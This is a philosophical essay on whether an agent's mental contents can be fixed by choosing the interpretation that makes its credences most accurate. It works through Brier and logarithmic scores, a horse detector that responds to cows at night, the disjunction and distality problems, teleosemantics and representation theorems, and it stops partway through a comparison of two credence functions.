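# Using the Accuracy of Credences to Choose Between Interpretations of What an Agent Thinks

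## Credences, contents and the score of an interpretation

Many mental states are about something, which philosophers call their content. A belief that spring is coming is about spring, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate. The content of a belief is a proposition that the believer takes to be true. Beliefs also vary in strength, and a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism*, Mary's credence that the horse Seabiscuit will win the race is the number she attaches to that hypothesis.

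An observer who could look inside Mary's head would find internal states. These are physical or computational states that one can describe (these cells are firing, at this rate) without mentioning the horse, the race or anything else they are about. An interpretation assigns contents to those states, in terms of how the world might be. The same agent can be more or less right about the world under different interpretations of the same states, which suggests choosing the interpretation that makes the agent's credences most accurate. Statisticians and philosophers have well-understood measures of accuracy, so the proposal is easy to state exactly, but it is much less clear whether it finds the correct interpretation.

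Marta is in her kitchen one evening when something drums on the window. Her brain enters a state, D, with a strength of 0.8, and she picks up an umbrella on her way out. One interpretation gives D the content "it is raining". Another gives it the content "the neighbour's sprinkler is hitting the window". In fact, the sky is clear and the sprinkler is on. Most people would say that Marta wrongly thinks it is raining.

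### Room for error

That verdict presupposes that misrepresentation is possible, meaning that a state's content can be false when the state occurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of a belief that today is sunny. Whether the belief is true depends both on the weather and on the belief being about sunshine rather than, say, heat. If the same brain state had a different content, it might be false on the same day instead of true. So a theory of content, together with the facts, determines how often an agent is mistaken.

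The simplest theory, which the entry calls the crude causal theory, handles this badly. It holds that a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F always causes it. Suppose that cats usually cause a certain belief in Joan, but one day a small fox causes it. Since cats are not the only cause, the belief cannot have the content "a cat is present" on this theory. At best, it has the disjunctive content "a cat or a small fox is present", in which case Joan made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any other apparent error, so the theory cannot account for false beliefs.

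Some things do carry meaning in this error-proof way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well. Thoughts are like the sentence in this respect, so a theory on which nobody can think anything false does not describe thought.

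In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about reading the internal states of neural networks, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) raise the further demand that a thinker's error be an error by the thinker's own lights, with no outside reader needed. A falsehood in Wikipedia, by contrast, is false only because of how people read it. This matters for any proposal to pick contents by score. If D is about sprinklers only because an observer found that this reading gave Marta a better score, then the content looks like the observer's and not Marta's. A defender of the proposal has to say either that the score is evidence of a content D already has, or that having a content just consists in coming out best on some such test.

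(The definition of misrepresentation comes from the study of all-or-nothing belief, and it needs some care with credences. Someone with credence 0.1 in a falsehood is in a state with a false content, but she is nearly right. Strength has to come into the reckoning, which is what the scores are for.)

### Computing the score

Suppose an agent has N internal states, and holds state i with credence x_i. Interpretation g assigns that state a proposition, whose truth value t_i(g) is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The score of the interpretation is

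S(g) = (1/N) Σ (x_i − t_i(g))²

and the procedure selects the interpretation with the lower S. This is squared error, also known as the Brier score: the average of the squared gap between credence and truth value. It has the same form as the formula for probabilistic forecasts in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, with one difference. A forecast comes with its event attached, whereas here the event depends on g.

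A single credence of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if its content is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if its content is false. On the evening with the clear sky, the procedure therefore misinterprets Marta, because the sprinkler reading of D has a lower score (0.04) than the rain reading (0.64).

A single evening is little evidence, but the index i can also run over repeated occurrences of one state. Suppose D occurs on ten evenings, with rain (and no sprinkler) on eight and the sprinkler (and no rain) on two. The rain reading then scores (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16, and the sprinkler reading scores (8 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.04)/10 = 0.52. The rain reading wins, even though it implies that Marta misrepresents the weather on two evenings. The procedure therefore allows for errors as long as the rival readings produce more of them, whereas the crude causal theory rules out error from the start. However,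 the disjunctive content "rain or sprinkler", which is true on all ten evenings, would score lower still, at 0.04.

The user of the formula has to make sure that both interpretations cover the same states and occasions, or an interpreter could improve a score by leaving out the occasions that score badly. S also weights every state equally, but one might reasonably care more about an agent's accuracy on the constants of physics than on the number of blades of grass on a lawn, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) observes, and so give the two different weights. Choosing weights is harder when the propositions themselves are in dispute, because the weight of a state would then depend on what the interpreter takes it to be about.

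### Where the measures come from

Squared error entered this literature from weather forecasting. Brier (1950) used it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop forecasters at the U.S. Weather Bureau from announcing whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His version adds the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice S for the same forecasts. Ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who couldn't tell the occasions apart could have done no better than to announce 0.3 every time, for a score of 0.42.

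That imaginary forecaster is perfectly calibrated, meaning that credences match frequencies, so propositions held at 0.3 are true three times in ten. Yet the forecasts are of little use for deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a given day, and their squared error is more than double that of the real ones. Calibration is therefore related to accuracy but distinct from it. Brier also compared a longer series of 85 forecasts with the observed frequencies, and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the probability at 0.8 or more. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

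What makes squared error hard to game is a property now known as strict propriety. A score is strictly proper if any probability assignment expects itself, and no other assignment, to do best on it. For squared error the proof takes one line. If your credence in a proposition is p, the squared error you expect from holding the number x is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p)

and this is smallest at x = p and nowhere else. The obvious alternative, the plain distance between credence and truth value, lacks the property. Someone with credence 0.7 expects a distance of 0.42 from announcing 0.7, but only 0.3 from announcing 1, and so has a reason to exaggerate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives a stranger case. Take three propositions of which exactly one must be true. Credence 1/3 in each has a total distance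 of 4/3 from the truth, while credence 0 in each, which is absurd, has a total distance of only 1.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the credence given to what turned out true, so lower is again better. The essay *Qualitatively Confused*, on the site Read the Sequences, uses the example of a credence of 0.7 that snow is white. With the essay's sign reversed to match the convention here, the penalty is 0.51 bits if snow is white and about 1.7 bits if it is not. For Marta's credence of 0.8, the penalties are 0.32 and 2.32 bits. In practice, the logarithmic score differs from squared error mainly at the extremes. The squared error for a single credence is never more than 1, but the logarithmic penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite. If an agent ever holds a state with credence 1, every interpretation on which that state is false even once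 scores infinitely badly, however well it does elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the demand that agents be able to make mistakes, including confident ones.

Neither score is uniquely correct. Leitgeb and Pettigrew's argument singling out squared error, described in the encyclopedia's supplement, relies on a premise about geometric distance for which they gave no independent reason. Williams and Pettigrew later derived a family of strictly proper scores from Frank Ramsey's remark that, for someone who is going to think the same way about all yellow toadstools, the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) extends a characterisation of the strictly proper measures from credences to estimates.

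### Turning the measures around

All of this work fixes the contents before the scoring starts. Brier's forecasters and their supervisors agreed on what "rain" meant, and someone wrote a 1 in the rain column when it fell. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage used squared error in an imaginary game, which Joyce (1998) describes in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. A miser receives a dollar and a list of propositions, writes a number beside each, and pays back part of the dollar according to the squared error. Joyce argues that credences which break the laws of probability are less accurate than they could be, whatever the world is like. He begins by saying that to specify a partial belief one must give a proposition and a strength. Pettigrew also starts from a set of propositions on which the agent has opinions.

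In Joyce's illustration, someone writes 0.6 beside X and 0.2 beside not-X. Under the Brier score, she loses 10 cents if X is true and 50 if it is false. With 0.7 and 0.3, she would have lost one cent less either way. But she can be criticized for this only because the second proposition is the negation of the first. The same two credences in unrelated propositions would be coherent. So an interpretation determines how coherent an agent is, as well as how accurate.

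Choosing contents by score holds the strengths still and lets the propositions vary. Most of what recommends a strictly proper score concerns the opposite direction. Suppose an observer can assign D any of several contents, each of them true on some proportion p of the evenings. With the credence at 0.8, the average squared error is

0.04p + 0.64(1 − p) = 0.64 − 0.6p

which falls in a straight line as p goes up and is lowest at p = 1. An interpreter who minimises it will therefore pass over a content that is true on eight evenings in ten, for which 0.8 is exactly the calibrated credence, and take one that is true on all ten, for which Marta is underconfident. Strict propriety does not help, because it compares different numbers for one proposition and has no bearing on different propositions for one number. Nor does switching to the logarithmic score, where the corresponding average is 2.32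 − 2p.

More generally, replacing a false content with a true one lowers the squared error of a single credence x by 2x − 1. The reduction is 0.6 for a credence of 0.8 and zero for a credence of 0.5. Below 0.5 the replacement increases the error, because a low credence is more accurate in a falsehood than in a truth. Truth value is the only feature of a content that affects the score. Graham Oddie has objected to accuracy measures on roughly these grounds, and the encyclopedia's entry on epistemic utility gives his example. The flag of Suriname has one star. One person is certain that it has two, and another splits her credence equally between two and three. Oddie holds that the first is closer to the truth, since two is nearer to one than three is, but the squared error, summed over the three propositions, is 2 for the first person and only 1.5 for the second. Philosophers disagree about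 whether this is a fault in a measure of accuracy, but it is a limitation in a test of content, because an interpretation's score does not improve when the false beliefs it assigns to an agent are closer to the truth.

The best reason to expect the correct interpretation to score well is probably the link between accuracy and action. Ben Levinstein, building on results of Mark Schervish, characterised strictly proper scores by measuring a credence by how well its holder fares, on average, across the decisions it might guide. If accurate credences tend to produce good decisions, then an agent that copes well with its surroundings is presumably fairly accurate under the correct interpretation. This is close to the principle of charity, that an interpretation should make the agent largely right, or largely reasonable. But the procedure requires an interpretation that makes the agent as right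 as possible, which is a much stronger condition. The argument also assumes that the agent's credence is in the very proposition the decision depends on, which is what the interpreter was trying to find out.

### Accurate agents and accurate interpretations

S(g) measures how accurate Marta is if g is correct, not how good g is as a theory of Marta. Assessing g as a theory requires its predictive accuracy, which is how well it predicts what Marta does. The two measures are easy to confuse because both compare numbers with outcomes and take an average, but the outcomes are facts about the weather for S(g) and facts about Marta's behaviour for predictive accuracy.

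Taking the umbrella counts as part of Marta's behaviour. Suppose she wants to stay dry and won't bother with an umbrella for a sprinkler next door. The rain reading then predicts that she takes the umbrella whenever D occurs, while the sprinkler reading predicts that she leaves it at home. If she takes it on all ten evenings, the rain reading predicts her behaviour correctly every time, including the two evenings when, on that reading, she is wrong about the weather. These predictions depend on the assumption about what she wants, because a belief predicts no action without a desire.

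Predicting an agent's behavior well can also require attributing less accurate credences to the agent. Suppose a gambler has watched a run of reds and bets as though the next spin were 70% likely to be black, on a wheel where the true chance is one half. Interpreting him as having credence 0.7 in black predicts his bets, but gives him an expected squared error of 0.29. Credence 0.5 would lower the error to 0.25, but would leave his bets unexplained. A psychologist would readily choose the first interpretation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Bayesian models in cognitive science as aiming at an empirically successful description of how a system makes inferences and decisions. That success depends on how well the model describes the system, not on how accurate the system's credences are.

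Formal work on interpretation differs in how much it considers an agent's internal states. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) treats a system as if it were trying to maximise the probability of some goal event, and contrasts this with a "consistent Bayesian interpretation", which gives meaning to the system's internal states as well as making sense of its behaviour. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, formulate rival hypotheses about meaning as statistical models with adjustable parameters. They test the interpretation, and the agent's own record of being right or wrong is at most part of the evidence.

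### Credences given and credences assigned

The formula for S(g) takes the numbers x_i as given, and the interpretation supplies only the propositions. The numbers have to come from something else, perhaps the agent's betting, its verbal reports or the intensity of the internal state. How far any of these fixes a unique set of numbers is a separate question.

In other schemes, the interpretation supplies the numbers too, by assigning each internal state a probability distribution over states of the world. D might receive 0.8 for rain and 0.2 for the sprinkler, or any other pair that adds up to 1. Since the numbers can vary, strict propriety applies again, so the distribution with the best average score is the one that matches the frequencies with which those states of the world accompany D. On the ten evenings above, those frequencies are 0.8 and 0.2.

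The result leaves no room for an agent to be miscalibrated. Suppose Marta is overconfident, and will bet on rain at odds that only a credence of 0.95 would justify. If the credence of 0.95 is given, and D is about rain, her average squared error is 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025, or about 0.18, and the excess over 0.16 is due to her overconfidence. If the interpreter may choose the credence as well, the best-scoring choice is 0.8, whatever she bets. She comes out calibrated, as any agent would, because the interpreter has taken the credence from the weather record. Her overconfidence shows only in her bets, which the score does not include.

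## A horse detector that also responds to cows at night

The rain reading of Marta's state D scored better than the sprinkler reading, but "rain or sprinkler" would have scored better still. A disjunction like this is always available, since "A or B" is true whenever A is. Philosophers who tried to explain content by causes or correlations ran into the same difficulty in the 1980s, and one of their examples is simple enough to score completely. Someone sees a cow through her window at night. The part of her brain that responds to horses also responds to the cow, and she takes it for a horse. Most people would call this a mistake, but she is right if the brain state means "horse or cow at night", just as Joan was right about the fox if her belief meant "a cat or a small fox is present".

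Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories traces its best-known form to Jerry Fodor's 1984 paper "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". Roche and Sober note in *Disjunction and Distality* that Fred Dretske had discussed the essentials a year earlier. Fodor was attacking the idea that a state represents whatever it correlates with. The brain state of the woman at the window correlates better with "horse or cow at night" than with "horse", so on that idea it would represent "horse or cow at night". In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor required a theory of content to distinguish a state that means "A or B" from one that means A and is sometimes wrong. This is hard because A and B can each produce either state.

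The cow example comes from the dialogue between johnswentworth and Petersen, who tentatively credits it to Fodor. johnswentworth then applies it to a neural network that removes noise from images. Given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the network might activate its internal representation of a horse and turn the picture into one of a horse. A researcher looking for internal activity that occurs if and only if a horse is present would instead find activity that occurs for horses and some cows. She might conclude that this activity represents several things, when it actually represents horses and the network is sometimes wrong. One commenter, using the example of a cat detector that also responds to raccoons, adds that the researcher's tool may be at fault, and that the network's real cat detector may never respond to raccoons.

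### One hundred encounters

In this invented example, a detector has 100 encounters, 50 with horses, 10 with cows at night and 40 with cows by day. It reads 0.9 for every horse and every cow at night, and 0.1 for every cow by day. An interpretation assigns the detector a content, and each reading counts as a credence in that content.

Under the content "horse", the detector is nearly right about the horses and the daytime cows, with a squared error of 0.01 each time, and badly wrong about the ten cows at night, with a squared error of 0.81. The average is

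(50 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81 + 40 × 0.01)/100 = 0.09

Under the interpretation "horse or cow at night", the content is true whenever the reading is 0.9 and false whenever it is 0.1, so the average squared error is 0.01. "Looks like a horse" also scores 0.01, assuming that these cows look like horses at night but not by day.

A tautology, such as "it is a horse or it is not", is true in all 100 encounters, so an interpreter who only wanted the agent to believe truths could do no better than to choose it. But it scores (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81)/100 = 0.33, because the readings of 0.1 for the daytime cows become very low credences in a truth. "Animal" scores 0.33 for the same reason.

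The tautology loses only because the interpreter has to use the detector's actual readings, including the low ones. If she could choose the credences along with the content, she would assign the tautology a credence of 1 in every encounter, for a perfect score of 0. On the 60 high readings alone, the tautology scores 0.01, the same as the disjunction, while "horse" scores 0.14. So it matters whether the detector registers a low credence in front of a daytime cow or simply does nothing. If it does nothing, one could argue that there is no credence to score, and then the tautology is again a candidate interpretation.

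The other scores follow from a simple rule. Call an encounter a mismatch if the reading is high and the content false, or the reading low and the content true. A mismatch costs 0.81 where a match costs 0.01, so if m is the proportion of mismatches,

S = 0.01 + 0.8m

"Horse" has ten mismatches and the tautology has forty. The lowest possible score is 0.01, which a content gets exactly when it is true in every encounter that produces a high reading and false in all the others. Choosing the content with the lowest score therefore means choosing a description of whatever triggers a high reading. "Horse" can tie for the lowest score only if the detector never makes a mistake about horses.

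"Horse" can still score better than one particular disjunction. Suppose that four of the ten cows at night produce the high reading and the other six produce 0.1. "Horse" now has four mismatches and scores 0.042, while "horse or cow at night" has six and scores 0.058. So the procedure can attribute errors to a detector that gets the difficult cases right more often than not. But the interpreter can describe the cows more finely. If the four that produced the high reading were the only ones standing side-on, then "horse, or cow standing side-on at night" has no mismatches and scores 0.01 again.

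One might try to exclude such contents in advance. Weksler argues in *Perception and Disjunctive Belief* that perception cannot have disjunctive content. One can't see a box as being blue or red, though one can think that it is. If the response to the cow is a perceptual state, this rules out "horse or cow at night" however well it scores. But the exclusion rests on a theory of perception, not on the score. It also doesn't rule out "looks like a horse", which has the same score of 0.01 and is not a disjunction, at least on its face.

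### Calibration favours "horse"

Squared error is the sum of a calibration term and a remainder, and in this example the two rank the contents differently. Group the encounters by reading. Let n_x be the share of encounters with reading x, and f_x the frequency with which the content is true in that group. Then

S = Σ n_x (x − f_x)² + Σ n_x f_x(1 − f_x)

The first sum is zero for a perfectly calibrated agent. The second is zero if the content is always true or always false within each group, and grows as the groups become more mixed.

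If the content is "horse", it is true for 50 of the 60 high readings, a frequency of about 0.833, and for none of the low readings. The calibration term is 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.833)² + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0)², or about 0.0067. If the content is the disjunction, it is true for all of the high readings and none of the low ones, so the calibration term is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0100.

| Content | Mismatches | Squared error | Calibration term | Remainder |
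|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 10 | 0.09 | 0.0067 | 0.0833 |
| Horse or cow at night | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Looks like a horse | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| Tautology | 40 | 0.33 | 0.3300 | 0 |

"Horse" is the best of the four by calibration alone. A credence of 0.9 fits a content that is true five times in six better than one that is always true, for which the detector is underconfident. "Horse" loses overall because of the remainder, which comes from the detector giving the same reading to horses and some cows. This same confusion leads people to say that the detector misrepresents the cows.

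The reversal holds only when cows at night make up less than a fifth of the high readings, and here they make up a sixth. With 45 horses and 15 cows at night, the calibration term for "horse" would be 0.0175, and the disjunction would do better on both counts.

Calibration is too easy to achieve for an interpreter to use it instead of squared error, even though it allows an agent to be wrong one time in ten about things it holds at 0.9. If the encounters are numbered so that the 60 high readings come first, the content "the number of this encounter is at most 54, or more than 96" is true in 54 of the 60 encounters with a high reading (90%) and in 4 of the 40 with a low reading (10%). Its calibration term is therefore zero, which is better than that of "horse", although the content has nothing to do with animals. Squared error doesn't favor "horse" either, since this content has ten mismatches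 and so scores 0.09, the same as "horse".

### What the agent expects

The figure of 0.09 has another source, which has nothing to do with cows. As the proof of strict propriety showed, an agent with credence p expects a squared error of (x − p)² + p(1 − p) from holding the number x. The number she actually holds is p, so she expects

(p − p)² + p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

The squared error she expects depends on how high her credence is, not on its content. With a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, she expects a squared error of 0.09, whether the credence is in "horse", "horse or cow at night" or any other proposition. An interpretation that changes the content of her state also changes what she is confident of, so her expectations about her own accuracy then concern the new content.

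So comparing contents requires information that her credence does not contain. This can come from the actual outcomes, as in the table, or from someone else's probabilities. If an observer gives a content probability r when the agent's credence is 0.9, the observer expects a squared error of 0.81 − 0.8r. An observer who knows how often the detector confuses cows with horses will give "horse" a probability of 5/6 and the disjunction a probability of 1 after a high reading, so the expected errors are 0.143 and 0.01. An observer who is sure that there are no cows in the district gives both contents the same probability, so he expects the same error for each and can't use it to choose between them.

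This is awkward for anyone who shares Petersen's view that misrepresentation has to be an error from the thinker's own point of view. If that point of view consists of her credences in the contents being compared, it doesn't favor any of them. She might have other relevant states, such as a readiness to be surprised when the animal moos, but those need interpreting too.

### The horse or its appearance

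The tie between "horse or cow at night" and "looks like a horse" is an instance of the distality problem. A horse in the field causes a pattern of light on the retina, which causes the brain state, and a theory of content has to say which link in this causal chain the state is about. In ordinary perception, it seems clear that the state is about the object. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, someone who sees a chair across the room represents a solid object and not a stream of light, since otherwise she would not try to sit on it.

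One commenter on the johnswentworth and Petersen dialogue takes the opposite view about neural networks. If a researcher's labels include "horse at night" but not "looks like a horse at night", the commenter argues, the mismatch between label and activity is the researcher's fault for listing only physical things. With the better label, the network makes no mistake. "Looks like a horse" does get the best possible score, which supports the commenter's view. But the same relabeling could be applied to every perceptual error, and all perception would then consist of correct reports about appearances.

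The choice between an object and its outward signs also matters outside philosophy. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of psychologists who disagree about whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track their behaviour. These psychologists can agree about everything the infants respond to and do, and still disagree about what the infants represent.

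In the 100 encounters, "looks like a horse" can only tie with "horse or cow at night", but a content about appearance often does better than contents about objects. If some of the horses are standing behind a hedge, so that they don't look like horses and the detector reads 0.1, each of these encounters is a mismatch for "horse" and for "horse or cow at night", but not for "looks like a horse". More generally, if a detector has two readings, one high and one correspondingly low, and objects affect it only through their appearance, no content about the object can have fewer expected mismatches than the content about the appearance. This requires that a high reading be more likely than not when the right appearance is present, and less likely than not when it is absent. Among things with the right appearance, the detector is equally likely to read high whether or not a horse is there, so calling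 the content false whenever the horse is missing can only add expected mismatches.

Roche and Sober examine the two problems together for theories that determine content purely from probabilities and causal relations. One of their theories says that a state's content is whatever is most probable given that the state occurs. On the high readings, this theory ranks contents exactly as squared error does, because the score there is 0.81 − 0.8r, which improves as the probability r goes up. It always ranks "X or Y" above X when X and Y are incompatible and each sometimes accompanies the state. But it can rank the object above the appearance, since a horse produces different retinal patterns on different occasions, and "horse" may be more probable than any one of them. Roche and Sober point out, however, that "horse" need not be more probable than the disjunction of all these patterns. "Looks like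 a horse" is more or less that disjunction.

Another of their theories works in the opposite direction, and selects whatever content makes the state most probable. This can favour "horse" over the disjunction if horses set off the state more reliably than cows at night do. However, it always prefers the nearer cause to the more distant one, so it gets the appearance where it should get the horse. Using the statisticians' correlation coefficient, which Fodor's informal talk of correlation did not mean, leads to the same failure. (It wouldn't help "horse" here anyway. In the 100 encounters, the correlation of a high reading with "horse" is 0.82, and with the disjunction it is 1.)

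Roche and Sober consider seven basic theories and 240 combinations of them. Some can handle disjunctions and some can handle distality, but none can do both, even though they only require a theory to give the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities. They did find a measure that passes both tests, the difference between the square of a content's probability given the state and the square of its probability beforehand. But there is no obvious reason to square the probabilities, and the measure fails if we also require that horses and cows at night each make the state more likely. Roche and Sober still think the research programme is worth pursuing. Their result suggests that, when we choose contents by accuracy, the trouble with the horse detector is not specific to squared error, and that a different formula using the same probabilities is unlikely to solve it completely.

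### What the detector was selected to track

If every encounter counts, the apparent errors count as evidence about the content. An interpreter could exclude them by using only encounters in good light, on the grounds that a state's content is whatever causes it under normal conditions, but "horse" would then only tie with other contents. With the ten cows at night removed from the record, "horse" scores 0.01. "Horse or cow at night" gets the same score, because the two contents have the same truth value in every remaining encounter, and so does "looks like a horse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection from Fodor that even if a state means "dog" under good conditions, one still has to explain why it keeps that meaning when the light is poor.

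Teleosemantics offers a more principled way of choosing which encounters matter. These theories hold that a state's content depends on the function of the state, or of the system that produces or uses it. In this sense of "function", the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, since hearts exist today because ancestral hearts pumped blood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a definition along these lines from the philosopher Karen Neander, on which an organ's function is whatever such organs did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and led natural selection to favour the genes behind them. A heart that fails to pump blood still has this function. In the same way, a detector whose function is to respond to horses can malfunction by responding to a cow, and this malfunction is a misrepresentation.

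Ruth Millikan's version shows most clearly how far this departs from accuracy. On her view, a signal means whatever had to be true for the mechanism that uses it to succeed in the way that explains why the mechanism exists. When a frog sees something small, dark and moving, its visual system sends a signal and its tongue shoots out. Frogs have this mechanism because it fed their ancestors, which it did only when there was food in front of them, so the signal means "frog food here". Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn other beavers, which dive for cover. The slap means danger because diving helped only when there was danger. The signals only need to have been right often enough for their users to benefit. If, to use an invented figure, one slap in ten coincided with danger, the slap would still mean danger, provided that a needless dive did little harm and a missed predator was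 fatal. Treated as a credence of 0.9 in "danger", it would have an average squared error of 0.73.

Under the theory, what the horse response to the cow at the window means depends on what that response did for the creature's ancestors. If it helped them to catch horses, then horses explain its success and cows at night do not, so the content is "horse". A commenter on the johnswentworth and Petersen dialogue objects that perhaps no ancestor ever saw a cow at night. Natural selection then could not have weeded out the response to such cows, and this particular cow has as good a claim as any particular horse to be part of what selection favoured. Millikan can reply that content depends on which conditions explain past successes, and that horses fully explain them even if nothing ever penalised a response to cows. This seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which of several equally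 true descriptions explains the success, because "horse" and "horse or cow at night" were true together on every ancestral occasion.

The commenter suggests looking at future selection instead. The response to the cow is an error if it will get the person killed, or if a friend will point out the horns and the person will then stop responding this way to such animals. But this makes tonight's error depend on what happens tomorrow. One of two people in exactly the same state at the same window could be mistaken while the other is not, because only one has an observant friend.

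Teleosemantics also has a version of the distality problem. Dretske's example is a bacterium that lives on the ocean floor and contains tiny magnets, which pull it towards magnetic north and so downwards, into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above the bacterium can lead it up to its death. The magnets then either misrepresent where the oxygen-free water is or correctly represent the direction of the local magnetic field, depending on which of the two they have the function of indicating. Natural selection favoured them for indicating the oxygen-free water by means of the field, so either could be their function.

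Dretske proposed in 1986 that a creature represents the distant thing if it can keep learning new ways of detecting it, since no finite list of signs will then cover everything it responds to. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is then complete. The proposal also seems to exclude innate perceptual systems. Millikan's theory does better here, because the frog is fed by the fly and not by the light reflected from it, but the question remains in dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Garson criticised Schulte's account and recommended a strategy like Dretske's, and Schulte responded in 2022.

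A different worry is that function and content may not depend on history. In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John discuss a creature that forms in a swamp by chance and is molecule for molecule identical to a living person. Its heart pumps blood, and it would be natural to say that the heart is for pumping blood. Standard teleosemantics has to deny this, and also to deny that the creature is thinking about the swamp when it complains of the smell. Ramana argues that evolution explains how functional things came to exist, whereas he wants to know what makes them functional.

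John proposes that a thing has a function if the shortest description of it includes an instruction to maximise some quantity. This test uses brevity much as statisticians use penalties for complexity. It doesn't refer to history, but John says that the length of a description depends on what the describer already knows. Steve takes this to mean that functions would be relative to an observer.

Neural networks at least have a known selection process, training, but one commenter on the johnswentworth and Petersen dialogue doubts that it would favour components with tidy functions, because it selects for the performance of the whole network. A network could recognise objects perfectly with components that respond to a horse, a cow at night, a submarine or the back leg of a tarantula, as long as it had enough of them and combined them suitably.

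### What the detector leads its owner to expect

Another commenter on the dialogue rejects teleosemantics because people can be right or wrong about whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet, even though their ancestors' survival never depended on it. A defender could reply that functions can come from learning as well as evolution, which many of these theorists accept. The commenter would instead ask what else the person at the window expects. If she is confident that she would see a horse when she pointed a flashlight at the animal, then she is objectively wrong when the light reveals a cow. If she thinks brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, then "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe what her state means.

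In the 100 encounters, this separates contents that squared error ranks wrongly or can't distinguish. Suppose her credence of 0.9 is in "horse or cow at night", and she knows that five in six such animals are horses. She should then expect to see a horse in the light with probability 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75. If her credence of 0.9 is in "horse", she should expect it with probability 0.9. "Looks like a horse" gives no particular probability, because it concerns only how the animal looks now. If she would bet at odds that fit 0.9 and not 0.75, that is evidence for "horse", even though she will lose her bets on ten of the sixty occasions when the detector reads high.

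So the commenter's proposal chooses the content by asking which interpretation fits the person's other expectations, not by the accuracy of her credences. It then uses what actually happens to decide whether she was mistaken. In effect, it assesses the interpretation by its predictive accuracy, so it can attribute errors that a search for the lowest squared error would remove.

It also partly answers the distality problem, for reasons close to Dretske's. The flashlight is a second way of finding out about the same animal, and offering it a carrot is a third. A person who expects all three to agree is treating them as signs of one thing. Someone could still insist that the content is "would look and behave like a horse under every test", and no further test would distinguish this from "horse". johnswentworth might not object to that reading, since he has some sympathy with another commenter's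 tentative view that beliefs are only about future observations.

A more serious problem is that expectations have contents too. The proposal assumes that the person expects to see a horse in the light. An interpreter determined to avoid attributing errors to her could say that she expects to see a horse or a cow by flashlight, in which case the cow is no surprise. Her behaviour counts against this if she is startled, looks again and puts the carrot away. But explaining this behaviour requires assumptions about what she wants and what else she believes, so the evidence for the content of one state comes from interpreting many states together. The detector in the table produces a reading and has no other states, so the flashlight test cannot be applied to it.

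## One agent described by two credence functions

The horse detector's readings counted as credences by stipulation. People don't display readings, so to score an interpretation of Marta, one first has to find out how confident she is. The traditional method, which goes back to Ramsey and de Finetti, is to look at how she would bet. If she would pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.8.

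Representation theorems extend this method from bets to preferences in general. They show that if a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, then exactly one probability function p, together with a utility function u, makes her an expected utility maximiser. In other words, she prefers one option to another exactly when it has the higher value of

Σ p(E) u(E)

where the sum runs over the events E that affect the outcome, and u(E) is how much she values what the option gives her if E happens. So it looks as though her preferences determine her credences, and the numbers x_i in the formula for S(g) are simply the values of p.

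### The same choices from different numbers

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that this follows only if we assume that people combine credences and utilities as the formula describes. With a different decision rule, the same preferences fit credences that break the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version of his example in which the credences are b = 9p + 1, so a certainty gets 10 and an impossibility gets 1. The new rule multiplies each utility by b and subtracts the utility from the result. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, every option gets nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of options stays the same.

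Numbers between 1 and 10 are awkward to compare with truth values of 0 and 1, but the trick also works on the usual scale. Let b = √p, and let the decision rule weight utilities by b². Then

Σ b(E)² u(E) = Σ p(E) u(E)

and no choice the person could make would tell us whether she has credences p and the ordinary rule or credences b and the new one.

Now suppose she has two internal states. The values of p for them are 0.6 and 0.3, so the values of b are about 0.77 and 0.55. Interpretation M1 makes both contents true, and M2 makes both false. The total squared errors are as follows.

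| Interpretation | Using p | Using b |
|---|---|---|
| M1 (both true) | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| M2 (both false) | 0.45 | 0.90 |

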